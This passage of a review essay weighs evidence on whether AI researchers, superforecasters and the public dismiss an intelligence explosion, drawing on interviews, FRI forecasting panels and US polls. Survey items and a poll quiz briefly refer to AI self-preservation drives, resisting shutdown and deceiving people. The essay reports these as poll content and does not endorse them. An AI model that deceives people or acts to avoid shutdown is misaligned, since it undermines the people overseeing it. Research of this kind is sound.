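Company researchers have incentives too. The more skeptical interviewees pointed out that AI companies depend on investors and gain by exaggerating what their systems can do. Field (2026) notes in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* that the companies often say in public that they are on track to build AI that designs its own successor. Several interviewees also said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the leading labs, which would produce a split between university and company researchers even if working at a lab changed nobody's mind.

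The four former company researchers had mixed views about how clear the path to automation was. If salaries and company loyalty were the only reasons for seeing a clear path, people who left should have become more doubtful, but four people are far too few to test this. The comparison between companies and universities also relies on small groups, of seven and nine people respectively. Field alone developed the categories for the main themes, and Claude, an AI model, sorted the interviewees' positions on the path to automation and several other questions.

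The split may get harder to resolve if companies keep models capable of AI research for their own use, because academics would have to rely on what the companies chose to tell them about the systems in dispute. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear opinion, half expected companies to keep such models internal, and a fifth expected a public release.

A professor from China reported that people on the social network Weibo also thought an intelligence explosion was impossible or years away, and that Chinese companies were more interested in making money from applications. Several interviewees with experience in Europe described similar skepticism there. These are impressions from a handful of people, but they suggest that Silicon Valley may be unusual.

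### Are the skeptics uninformed?

One of the PhD students interviewed doubted that most AI researchers even think about the problem. Field's survey had examined this directly. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 (10%) replied. About two-thirds were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Most of the AI safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship programme to which Field belonged.

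Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field drew these from objections AI researchers raised in 42 earlier interviews about risk. Seven of the statements are relevant to the disagreement.

| Statement | Share agreeing | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
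| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

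Field found two clusters of views, one of AI as a controllable tool and the other of AI as an uncontrollable agent. People who leaned toward the first tended to think that future AI will have no goals of its own, that anyone can switch it off, and that warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated. They also wanted AGI sooner. In the second view, AI is more like a new species than a piece of software and is likely to develop a drive to preserve itself.

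These clusters are tendencies, and many people held a mixture of views. Field linked two answers when their correlation was at least 0.25, a level at which one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. At least a fifth of respondents agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that such risks are overstated, which is consistent if they think the danger is real but other people exaggerate it.

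In the survey that Tech Brew described, researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely than others to favor fast development and to see more benefits than risks.

Field also asked how well respondents knew four concepts from AI safety. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as staying switched on. Sixty-three percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The abstract gives the share who had heard of it as 21%, which can't be right, because in the detailed results 37% knew at least a little about it. A third of respondents knew no more than the name of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend.

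The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with these concepts, and Field suggests that communication about AI safety should begin by explaining them. On this interpretation, many skeptics have never encountered the arguments, rather than having considered and rejected them. This unfamiliarity probably affected at least some respondents' opinions.

But causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to study how it might go wrong. Another of the four concepts was "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Few researchers would come across this term in ordinary machine learning work, so those who know it have probably read the literature on AI risk, which mostly attracts people who take the risk seriously.

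The few safety researchers could produce some of the pattern by themselves. Field's percentages for respondents' occupations fit 86 people rather than 111, which would make eight of them safety researchers. Probably only seven of those rated the statements, because every average in their column is a whole number of sevenths. If concern and knowledge of the concepts were unrelated among 80 ordinary researchers, adding eight safety researchers who were each two standard deviations above the others' average on both measures would raise the correlation across the whole group to 0.27, enough to count as a link in Field's analysis. The real gap was smaller on some questions. For example, safety researchers and academics differed by about 1.4 standard deviations on whether catastrophic risks are overstated. The safety researchers therefore probably explain only part of the pattern.

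Separating the two explanations would require teaching the concepts to a random selection of researchers and seeing whether their views changed. Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four articles and then rate the statements again. But one brief reading is too little to teach anyone a whole subject, so even a clear result would be weak evidence about the effects of proper study.

Lack of information can't explain all the skepticism. Field cites Yann LeCun as putting the risk of catastrophe at effectively zero. LeCun shared computing's Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent people warning of that risk, and has argued with them in public for years. The 25 interviewees were also well informed, yet 16 gave technical reasons to doubt an explosion. Safety researchers were themselves somewhat less familiar than other respondents with standard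 machine learning concepts.

### Calls to slow down

By 2026, leading researchers were discussing an intelligence explosion openly. Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Eric Horvitz co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026). Horvitz's 2009 panel had wanted to tell the public that such an outcome was unlikely. The 2026 paper is about what to do in an explosion, so co-writing it does not prove that he changed his mind about the odds, but he evidently thought the possibility deserved serious study. The same month, Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reported that some of the field's leading figures thought the world was not ready for a rapid intelligence explosion.

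As of July, 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. They wrote that it was hard to predict how much automation would speed up progress, but that there was "a real risk" of AI advancing faster than people could understand or control it. In a comment published with the statement, one supporter went further and wrote of "the coming intelligence explosion".

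The statement confirms that concern is widespread inside the companies, but because it is a petition, the number of signatures doesn't show how many employees disagreed. Employees could also sign it without expecting an intelligence explosion. Someone who thought an explosion had a 5% chance of happening could consider that a real risk and want the means to slow down if it happened.

A survey would be better evidence. More than half of the researchers in the November 2026 survey favored slowing or stopping, and Sandle took this to mean that unease had spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. But he does not say in his summary who ran the survey, how many people answered, how they were chosen or exactly what they were asked.

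Without these details, nobody can tell how much opinion has changed. A rise from the 35% who preferred slower progress in the 2023 AI Impacts survey would be striking if the two surveys had used similar questions and samples. The new figure also combines people who want to slow progress with people who want to stop it, and these are very different policies. People can want either without expecting an intelligence explosion. Of the 25 people Field and colleagues interviewed, six worried that automated AI research would concentrate power, and six worried that it would take people's jobs or make them irrelevant. Both could happen without an intelligence explosion.

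## Forecasting panels of experts, superforecasters and the public

Respondents to an ordinary survey lose nothing by being wrong. AI Impacts, for example, paid its respondents $50 regardless of their forecasts. Forecasting panels try to make people more careful by rewarding accuracy and asking for reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, has run two that deal with advanced AI: a tournament in 2022 and a monthly panel that began in 2025.

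The forecasting panels found little outright dismissal of AGI. Experts and accurate forecasters typically thought it more likely than not by 2100, but they gave it very little chance by 2030, and many doubted that it would transform the economy quickly. The public expected less from AI than the experts did. Some of the panels' best-known numbers are unreliable because small differences in wording changed the answers substantially.

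### How a panel differs from a poll

A panel question needs a checkable outcome, so FRI asks what score the best model will have achieved by the end of 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a PhD student several days, rather than whether AI will become good at mathematics. Respondents see past scores and the rules for settling the question before they answer, and they explain their forecasts in writing. FRI also surveys the same people again, which Sarma and colleagues think may help distinguish real changes of mind from noise.

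For questions that will be settled soon, FRI rewards accuracy with a scoring rule that gives forecasters the best expected score when they report what they believe. Under one common rule, the penalty is the square of the error. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely and says so has an expected penalty of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²). Saying 50% raises the expected penalty to 0.25, and saying 100% raises it to 0.30.

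Forecasts for distant years such as 2100 can't be scored in time to reward the people who made them, so FRI rewards participants for predicting what the others will forecast. If the others are sensible, the best way to predict their answers is to think hard about the question. But the method also rewards anyone who correctly predicts a mistake that everyone else is making.

### The tournament of 2022

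The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. It included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the results with FRI. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on political questions that resolve within a year or two. The experts studied AI, nuclear war, biological threats or dangers to human survival in general. Participants made forecasts alone, then argued about them in teams, and FRI offered money for persuading others.

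People disagree about what AGI is, so the tournament's organizers asked forecasters for the probability that Nick Bostrom would say by a given year that AGI exists. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports the median answers.

| Group | Number answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
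| AI experts only | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

The superforecasters nearly dismissed Kurzweil's date of 2029, but they did not dismiss AGI itself. The experts considered AGI by 2050 more than twice as likely as the superforecasters did. However, only about a third of the superforecasters and fewer than a fifth of the experts answered this question, and five AI specialists are too few to represent their field.

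Another question, which did not depend on Bostrom's judgment, asked when a single AI system would pass four tests: a two-hour Turing test with judges trying to identify it as a machine, questions from many fields, programming problems like those in job interviews, and the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which it had to learn in at most 100 hours of play. The median dates were 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for experts. The Turing test resembles the one in Kurzweil's bet with Kapor, so on this question too the superforecasters' median was about three decades later than Kurzweil's date.

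The superforecasters were far more skeptical about explosive economic growth than about AGI itself. They gave a 2.75% chance that the world economy would exceed its previous annual peak by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The experts gave 19%. Most of the superforecasters therefore seem to have expected AGI this century without the explosive growth that many enthusiasts think it would bring.

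A follow-up survey shows that superforecasters held some of their views loosely. After the tournament, FRI asked directly about AGI by 2070, without rewarding accuracy. It defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labor, or an equally profound transformation. The median forecast from 78 superforecasters was 13%, whereas a straight line between their tournament forecasts for 2050 and 2100 gives about 42%.

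The definition was stricter and many more people answered, which may explain much of the drop. Some respondents may also have expected Bostrom to announce AGI before other people would. But the follow-up answers were also inconsistent. About 38% of superforecasters agreed that AGI would arise within fifty years, while only 26% gave it at least even odds by 2070, two years earlier. The group also gave growth above 15% a 3.8% chance by 2070 and a 3% chance by 2100, although the longer period includes the shorter one. People who are good at forecasting elections and wars may still have inconsistent beliefs about machines that don't yet exist, and Hadshar notes that there is little evidence on how well superforecasters do over such long periods.

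### Four months of argument

Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about danger from AI. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence carefully, but less so if they were looking for evidence to confirm their existing views. Participants who were strongly worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future, when any embarrassment over being wrong was far off, but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried other participants were.

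Participants offered more mundane explanations in comments on the announcement. They had argued by leaving written notes for teammates they barely knew. One recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time the subject was no longer fresh, and another wanted phone calls. The evidence fits both accounts, and a tournament with live conversation might have produced more agreement.

About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so part of the gap between the two groups may reflect differences between people inside and outside that movement. Half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. If the experts who stayed were unusually committed to their views, they would have been hard to persuade.

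The participants most and least concerned about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-term indicators, so near-term events may not settle their disagreement about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on the 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025.

### A panel that meets every month

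In June 2025, FRI began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it plans to run for three years. Each monthly survey, or wave, has five or six questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three waves, in which 339 experts took part: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also answered.

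FRI wanted experts whom a government might consult. It invited highly cited researchers, researchers with top-rated conference papers, leading economists, contributors to the most advanced models and staff at policy institutes. It also let invitees recommend others. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year and can win prizes for accurate forecasts and good explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

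About 7% of the people on FRI's recruitment lists took part (280 of 4,013). Supporters of effective altruism were overrepresented, making up 28% of respondents but 14% of the people FRI had set out to sample. When FRI gave their answers less weight, the overall results barely changed. Weighting can correct for affiliation, age or employer, but not for the absence of people who, like Dreyfus, refuse to take such surveys because they consider them misguided.

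Most members of the public panel had already shown unusual persistence in FRI projects lasting several weeks. FRI recruited more Republicans over fifty and more people without a college education, then weighted the answers to match the US population. These steps should balance the panel by age, income and party, but probably not by interest in forecasting.

### Experts expect more than the public

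The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median public forecast was for less AI progress than the median expert forecast in 71% of comparable cases, and for more in 21%. For 2030, experts expected the best AI to score 75% on FrontierMath, while the public expected 50%. Experts thought generative AI would assist with 18% of US work hours, compared with 10% for the public.

The public forecast less progress than the experts but did not dismiss AI progress. FRI had told respondents that AI was assisting with about 2% of work hours, and the public predicted a fivefold increase within a few years. The two groups' opinions also overlapped heavily. A randomly chosen expert would predict faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups were identical. Careless answers probably don't explain the gap, because members of the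 public who had forecast accurately in earlier studies did not consistently expect more or less progress than those who had forecast badly.

The public also expected less harm than experts did. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, compared with the public's 35%. The median expert also gave a 2% chance that by 2100 AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period if progress to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid.

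The experts disagreed widely. In 2025 they were asked how likely it was that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of them gave at least 81% and another quarter gave 30% or less. The event occurred in September 2026. The experts' professions explained little of the disagreement. FRI made 408 comparisons between the four kinds of expert and found significant differences in 32, when chance alone would produce about 20.

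This is surprising because company researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues saw a clearer path to automated AI research than academics did. One reason for the difference may be that only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry experts worked at the five leading AI companies that FRI named. The questions were also very different, and academics and company researchers can agree about how much electricity AI will use in 2030 while disagreeing about whether it will ever design its own successor.

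### The AGI forecasts of 2026

LEAP asked about AGI between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published that June, defines AGI as commercially available AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

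The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most LEAP panelists would agree that such AI existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. On the same assumption, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI comes this century. The experts put the chance of that at 80%, and the chance that it comes by 2050 if it does at 50%, so the overall chance by 2050 is only 40%. A straight line between their figures for 2050 and 2065 reaches 50% around 2057. This estimate is rough because the medians may come from different people. On this estimate, though, the LEAP experts are more skeptical than the conference authors in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, who gave 2047 for HLMI, a harder standard.

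The remaining 20% includes scenarios where AGI comes after 2100 and scenarios where it comes but most panelists refuse to call it AGI, so it doesn't measure dismissal either.

FRI's summary covers AGI dates only for experts and superforecasters, but it gives all three groups' forecasts of when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The public's median date was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. The public was also less hopeful, with 42% expecting AI's effect on the United States over twenty years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts.

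FRI repeated a question about AI's impact by 2040 to see how views had changed since 2025. Respondents used a ten-point scale on which credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, average ratings rose modestly, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. Because these were the same people, a change in who replied cannot explain the rise. Fifteen percent of participants raised their forecast by more than a point, while 11% lowered theirs by more than a point.

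### A share of votes is not a probability

LEAP's first wave described three possible worlds at the end of 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and finishes years of research in days or weeks. In the "slow" one, it is a capable assistant that rarely solves difficult problems in a new way. In November 2025, FRI reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance. FRI used the 23% figure to show that experts doubted the predictions of AI company leaders.

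FRI had asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030, not how likely each scenario was. Bouchard (2025) quotes the question in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* and compares it to an election, where a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

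Two experts who both answered 23% could have held very different beliefs. Suppose Ana thinks rapid progress has a 5% chance. She expects 80% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't, so she should answer 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20%, or 23%. Ben thinks rapid progress has a 30% chance, and expects 70% of panelists to choose it if it happens and 3% if it doesn't, so he also answers 23%. Their identical answers don't show that Ana comes close to dismissing rapid progress while Ben takes it seriously.

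Many respondents probably didn't do this arithmetic. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal argues that some instead gave their own probability of rapid progress, and one superforecaster admitted doing so. It is now impossible to tell which question each person answered. The scenario descriptions ran to more than three pages, with no reminder of the question at the end.

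By early December, FRI had corrected its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger of FRI defended the original question because an expert's prediction about the panel can be scored, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. He also pointed out that the report's main findings had other support. Both points are reasonable, but the 23% still doesn't measure how likely experts think the rapid scenario is. As titotal suggests, FRI could have asked for each person's own probability and then added a question about the panel for scoring.

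The three options also left no choice for someone who expected AI to stall completely. Even the slow scenario had AI handling about half of freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots loading dishwashers in some homes. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that "slow" was still the best match for such a person, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true. So the people who chose "slow" may include both those who expected AI to stop improving and those who were more impressed by it than FRI was.

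The 2026 AGI question also depends on the panel's opinion, but it asks for a probability, so Ana and Ben could give different answers. They would be estimating the chance that most panelists *agree* AGI exists. An expert who is sure that AGI will come in 2040, but expects colleagues to argue about it for another decade, should answer 2050.

### One in thirty million

The other wording problem comes from an experiment that Grace and colleagues cite. Alongside the 2022 tournament, FRI surveyed 912 college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States. When they answered in percentages, their median estimates were 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

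In a follow-up, FRI showed people from the same sample a list of ten probabilities, such as the chance of a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to express the risk of extinction as "1 in X". The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause, a drop that Bouchard puts at 750,000-fold. For extinction caused by AI, it fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower than 2%.

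The graduates looked worried about AI or dismissive of it depending on how FRI asked, since a 2% chance of extinction is alarming and a 1 in 30 million chance is practically zero. Neither figure is clearly their true estimate. Some graduates may have written 2% just to mean "extremely unlikely", but odds in the form "1 in X" remind people of lotteries, and a list that includes lightning deaths and future presidents encourages very low estimates.

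FRI changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the study cannot show which change mattered more. A reader of FRI's announcement suggested giving one group the examples as percentages and another group a list of more common events, such as rolling a five or dying in a car accident.

Nobody tested the experts in this way. One FRI employee, speaking personally, expected the effect to be weaker among experts because most had already thought about the subject, and weaker among superforecasters because they are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter replied that the effect was so large that even a much weaker version would matter. If the experts' estimates had fallen by only a factor of a thousand, their 3% estimate of the chance of extinction from AI would have become about 1 in 33,000.

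## Opinion polls of the general public

FRI's public panelists were probably more patient and curious than most people. Opinion polls reach a wider range of people, but most of their questions about AI are about worries, such as whether it will do more harm than good. Few cover what people expect AI to be able to do, and by when.

The polls that cover this question suggest that most Americans don't dismiss radical AI forecasts. A large majority expect somebody to build AI that matches human experts, and a smaller majority expect AI that far exceeds them. Many doubt that such AI will come by 2030, and few expect the quick jump from matching experts to far exceeding them that Good described. Most are also worried, including many who don't expect such AI soon.

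### Whether it will happen at all

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, commissioned the poll with the most direct questions on this topic. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults online between September 29 and October 5, 2025, and reported the results in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Respondents read descriptions of two kinds of AI. "Expert-level AI" would pursue complex goals on its own and "perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks", such as running a scientific research project from start to finish. "Superhuman AI" would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

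The pollsters asked when each kind of AI would arrive and offered "never" as an answer. Very few respondents chose "never" for either kind, though respondents thought superhuman AI would take much longer. The pollsters also asked whether people would develop such AI or something would prevent it.

| Group | Expect expert-level AI | Expect something to prevent it | Expect superhuman AI | Expect something to prevent it |
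|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 75% | 15% | 67% | 23% |
| College graduates | 80% | 12% | 70% | 20% |
| Others | 72% | 17% | 65% | 24% |
| High score on a quiz about current AI | 86% | 8% | 77% | 15% |
| Moderate score | 74% | 16% | 66% | 24% |
| Low score | 59% | 26% | 54% | 31% |
| Claim advanced or expert knowledge of AI | 71% | 25% | 59% | 36% |

About one in ten adults were not sure. Not all of the 23% who expected something to prevent superhuman AI were dismissing it. That figure combines people who thought the technology would fall short with people who thought governments would step in, and the second group presumably believed superhuman AI could otherwise be built.

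Education made only a modest difference. Quiz scores made a much larger one, with low scorers more doubtful about advanced AI. But the poll doesn't show that doubters are simply uninformed, because the quiz partly tested belief in AI. To get full marks, respondents had to agree that AI can already deceive people and act to stop anyone shutting it down, and fewer than half got either of these right. A person who thinks little of AI would lose marks on such questions and would also doubt that it will ever match an expert. Moreover, respondents who claimed advanced knowledge were more doubtful than average.

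The descriptions may have made the forecasts seem more believable. They named companies working on each kind of AI and stated that many AI researchers thought superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. The typical researcher in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave such a jump only a 10% chance within two years. Bryson Gillette still found that few people thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI. Without the description, the number might have been even lower.

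The sponsor's interest in limiting superhuman AI is a reason for caution, since people who expect such AI and consider it dangerous are more likely to support limits. However, the descriptions mentioned arguments on both sides, and the finding about a rapid jump doesn't obviously help the sponsor's case.

*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports an Elon University poll from May 2026 in which 16% of US adults expected AI never to affect them significantly. Another 18% said it already heavily influenced their daily routine, and 45% expected it to do so within five years. The 16% are the nearest thing to a count of people who think the whole subject is overblown, but some of them may be retirees who expect AI to transform the workplace.

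### Whether it will happen by 2030

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, polled US adults and its own staff in August 2026. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among those who answered, 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

The polls' methods differed in ways that affect this comparison. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean summary of the report. Half of them answered questions about 2027 and half about 2030. The internal staff poll had 1,334 respondents from every department. Both groups judged when AI could do each of eight tasks, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level discovery, as well as a skilled professional. They were asked to ignore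 whether anyone would use AI for the task.

Between 12% and 21% of adults answered "don't know", depending on the question, and Sacher and colleagues left them out of the percentages. If the question about Nobel-level discoveries had a similar share of "don't know" answers, 31% to 34% of all the adults expected AI to reach that level by 2030. The 61% of respondents with an opinion who did not expect this could have expected it in 2035 or ruled it out forever, so the poll measures doubt about the date but not how many people dismissed the idea altogether.

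US workers and Anthropic's staff largely agreed on what AI could already do, so the public's doubts about 2030 don't seem to come from a low opinion of current AI. The two groups disagreed about how fast it would improve and how much it would help them. On average, US workers thought AI would be able to do 28% of their work by 2030, while Anthropic's staff thought it would be able to do 75% of theirs. Among people who used AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of other users.

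Sacher and colleagues think the gap comes from the groups' different experiences of AI rather than different theories of how it affects the economy. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. A former company researcher gave Field and colleagues a similar explanation. But, as in those interviews, employees' financial interests and the tendency of believers to join AI companies could also explain the gap. The staff's 91% is evidence of what one AI company's employees believe and is not a neutral expert benchmark.

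Taken together, the public's answers are far from dismissive. Anthropic's economists entered each respondent's answers into a model of the economy and calculated the growth they implied for the United States in 2030. The median was 17.1% for staff, above the 15% a year that superforecasters had thought so unlikely for the world economy. For the public it was 5.4%, more than twice the usual US rate in recent decades. Few respondents would have given that number if asked directly, and another model might produce a different one. Still, someone who expects AI to do a quarter of everyone's work within four years is forecasting a large economic change, even if they don't think of it that way.

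Public expectations may also be rising. Park reports that when Morning Consult asked the questions again in late September, 44% of respondents expected Nobel-level AI by 2030. Answers to that question had changed the most. OpenAI published its solution to a Millennium Prize problem between the two polls, which may have changed some minds. But two polls a month apart are not enough to establish a trend.

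Evidence from outside the United States is mostly about AI's effects on everyday life. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* includes results from a 2025 survey by the polling company Ipsos of 23,216 adults in 30 countries. Two-thirds agreed that AI products would profoundly change their daily lives within three to five years, and more than 80% agreed in China, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. But of those who answered a question about their own jobs, 56% thought AI was unlikely to replace them within five years. Neither result measures how many people expect human-level AI, because AI could profoundly change daily life without reaching human level.

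### A forecast on which the public and researchers agree

Anthropic's polls suggest that people who work on AI expect far more of it than the public does. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) found a much smaller difference on the question of when AI would have experiences of its own, such as seeing, or feeling pleasure and pain. The survey, conducted in May 2024, covered 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and 825 US adults. As in the AI Impacts surveys, some respondents gave probabilities and others gave years.

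| Median answer | AI researchers | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that such AI existed in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year of a 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year of a 90% chance | 2100 | 2075 |
| Chance that it will never exist | 10% | 25% |

Both groups gave 2050 as the year when the chance reaches 50%. When Dreksler and colleagues combined the two forms of the question, they found no significant difference between the groups' typical dates.

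The public's answers conflict, however. Adults asked for years gave a median of 2075 for when such AI would be 90% likely, but adults asked for probabilities gave a median of only 60% by 2100. The main reason is probably that the question about years did not allow "never" as an answer. Someone who sees a 25% chance that AI will never have experiences cannot name a year when the probability reaches 90%, because it never rises above 75%. The shared date of 2050 has the same weakness, but it affects fewer people, because only those who put the chance of "never" above 50% had no true answer.

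The last row of the table is therefore a better measure of dismissal, and the groups differed on it. Half the adults gave at least a 25% chance that AI would never have experiences, while half the researchers gave 10% or less. Few people in either group seem to have been certain.

Dreksler and colleagues also asked whether AI would need experiences of its own to perform various tasks at a human level. Most of the public thought AI would need them to be a therapist, a judge or the author of a complex book. Most researchers did not think AI would need them for any of the tasks. This difference could explain some of the public's doubt about expert-level AI. A member of the public who thinks machines will never feel anything may conclude that they will never match human judges, while a researcher with the same view of machines can still expect them to outperform every human judge. Similar reasoning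 may explain some of the "never" votes at Dartmouth in 2006.

### Expecting harm is not doubting the technology

Journalists and researchers often cite a pair of surveys by the Pew Research Center (2025) as evidence that the public is skeptical of AI. Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. The experts lived in the United States, had written papers or given talks for recent AI conferences, and confirmed that their work involved AI. Pew also interviewed 30 of them at length.

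The groups differed most over how AI would affect work in the next twenty years. Stanford HAI reports that 73% of experts but only 23% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs. The gap was almost as large for the economy (69% and 21%), and smaller for medical care (84% and 44%) and schools (61% and 24%). Few people in either group expected AI to be good for elections. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, discussed these results in an interview with Wiblin, whose summary calls the gap between the public and AI insiders "night and day".

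But these questions asked whether AI's effects would be good, not how capable AI would become. Someone who expects AI to take most jobs by 2040 would say its effect on work will be bad, but so might someone who expects it only to make customer service worse.

Another Pew question gives a better idea of what people expected. The public expected more disruption to jobs than experts did. Sixty-four percent of the public thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over twenty years, compared with 39% of experts, and only 14% of the public thought it would make little difference, compared with 33% of experts. The reverse was true for truck drivers. Sixty-two percent of experts expected fewer jobs for them, but only 33% of the public did, perhaps because experts had followed self-driving vehicles more closely.

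A misprint in the highlights of Stanford HAI's chapter on public opinion makes the public look more skeptical than it is. The highlights report that experts expected AI to assist with 80% of US work hours by 2030, while the public expected 10%. The chapter itself gives the experts' figure as 18%, which is what LEAP found. The experts' forecast was therefore less than twice the public's, rather than eight times as high.

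Worry also seems to be common among educated people, who are more likely to expect advanced AI. Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025, and 64% feared that people would lose jobs to AI. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent* notes that this fear was more common among more educated respondents. Similarly, in the Future of Life Institute's poll, 79% of those who scored highly on the quiz about current AI considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers.

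### Five ways to ask whether AI is moving too fast

In five national polls in 2026, majorities of 55% to 77% said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects the questions, which differ more than the headlines suggest.

| Pollster and dates | Sample | What the question asked | Too fast, slow down or stop | Pace about right | Too slow or speed up |
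|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January 23–26 | 1,005 voters | Whether the use of AI is moving too quickly, too slowly or at the right pace | 59% | 33% | 6% |
| CBS News/YouGov, September 16–18 | 2,051 adults | What US companies should do about the speed of AI research and development | 55% (12% stop) | 37% | 7% |
| Quinnipiac, September 24–27 | 1,202 adults | Whether companies should stop or slow work on powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, keep the current pace or move faster | 77% (30% stop) | 14% | 5% |
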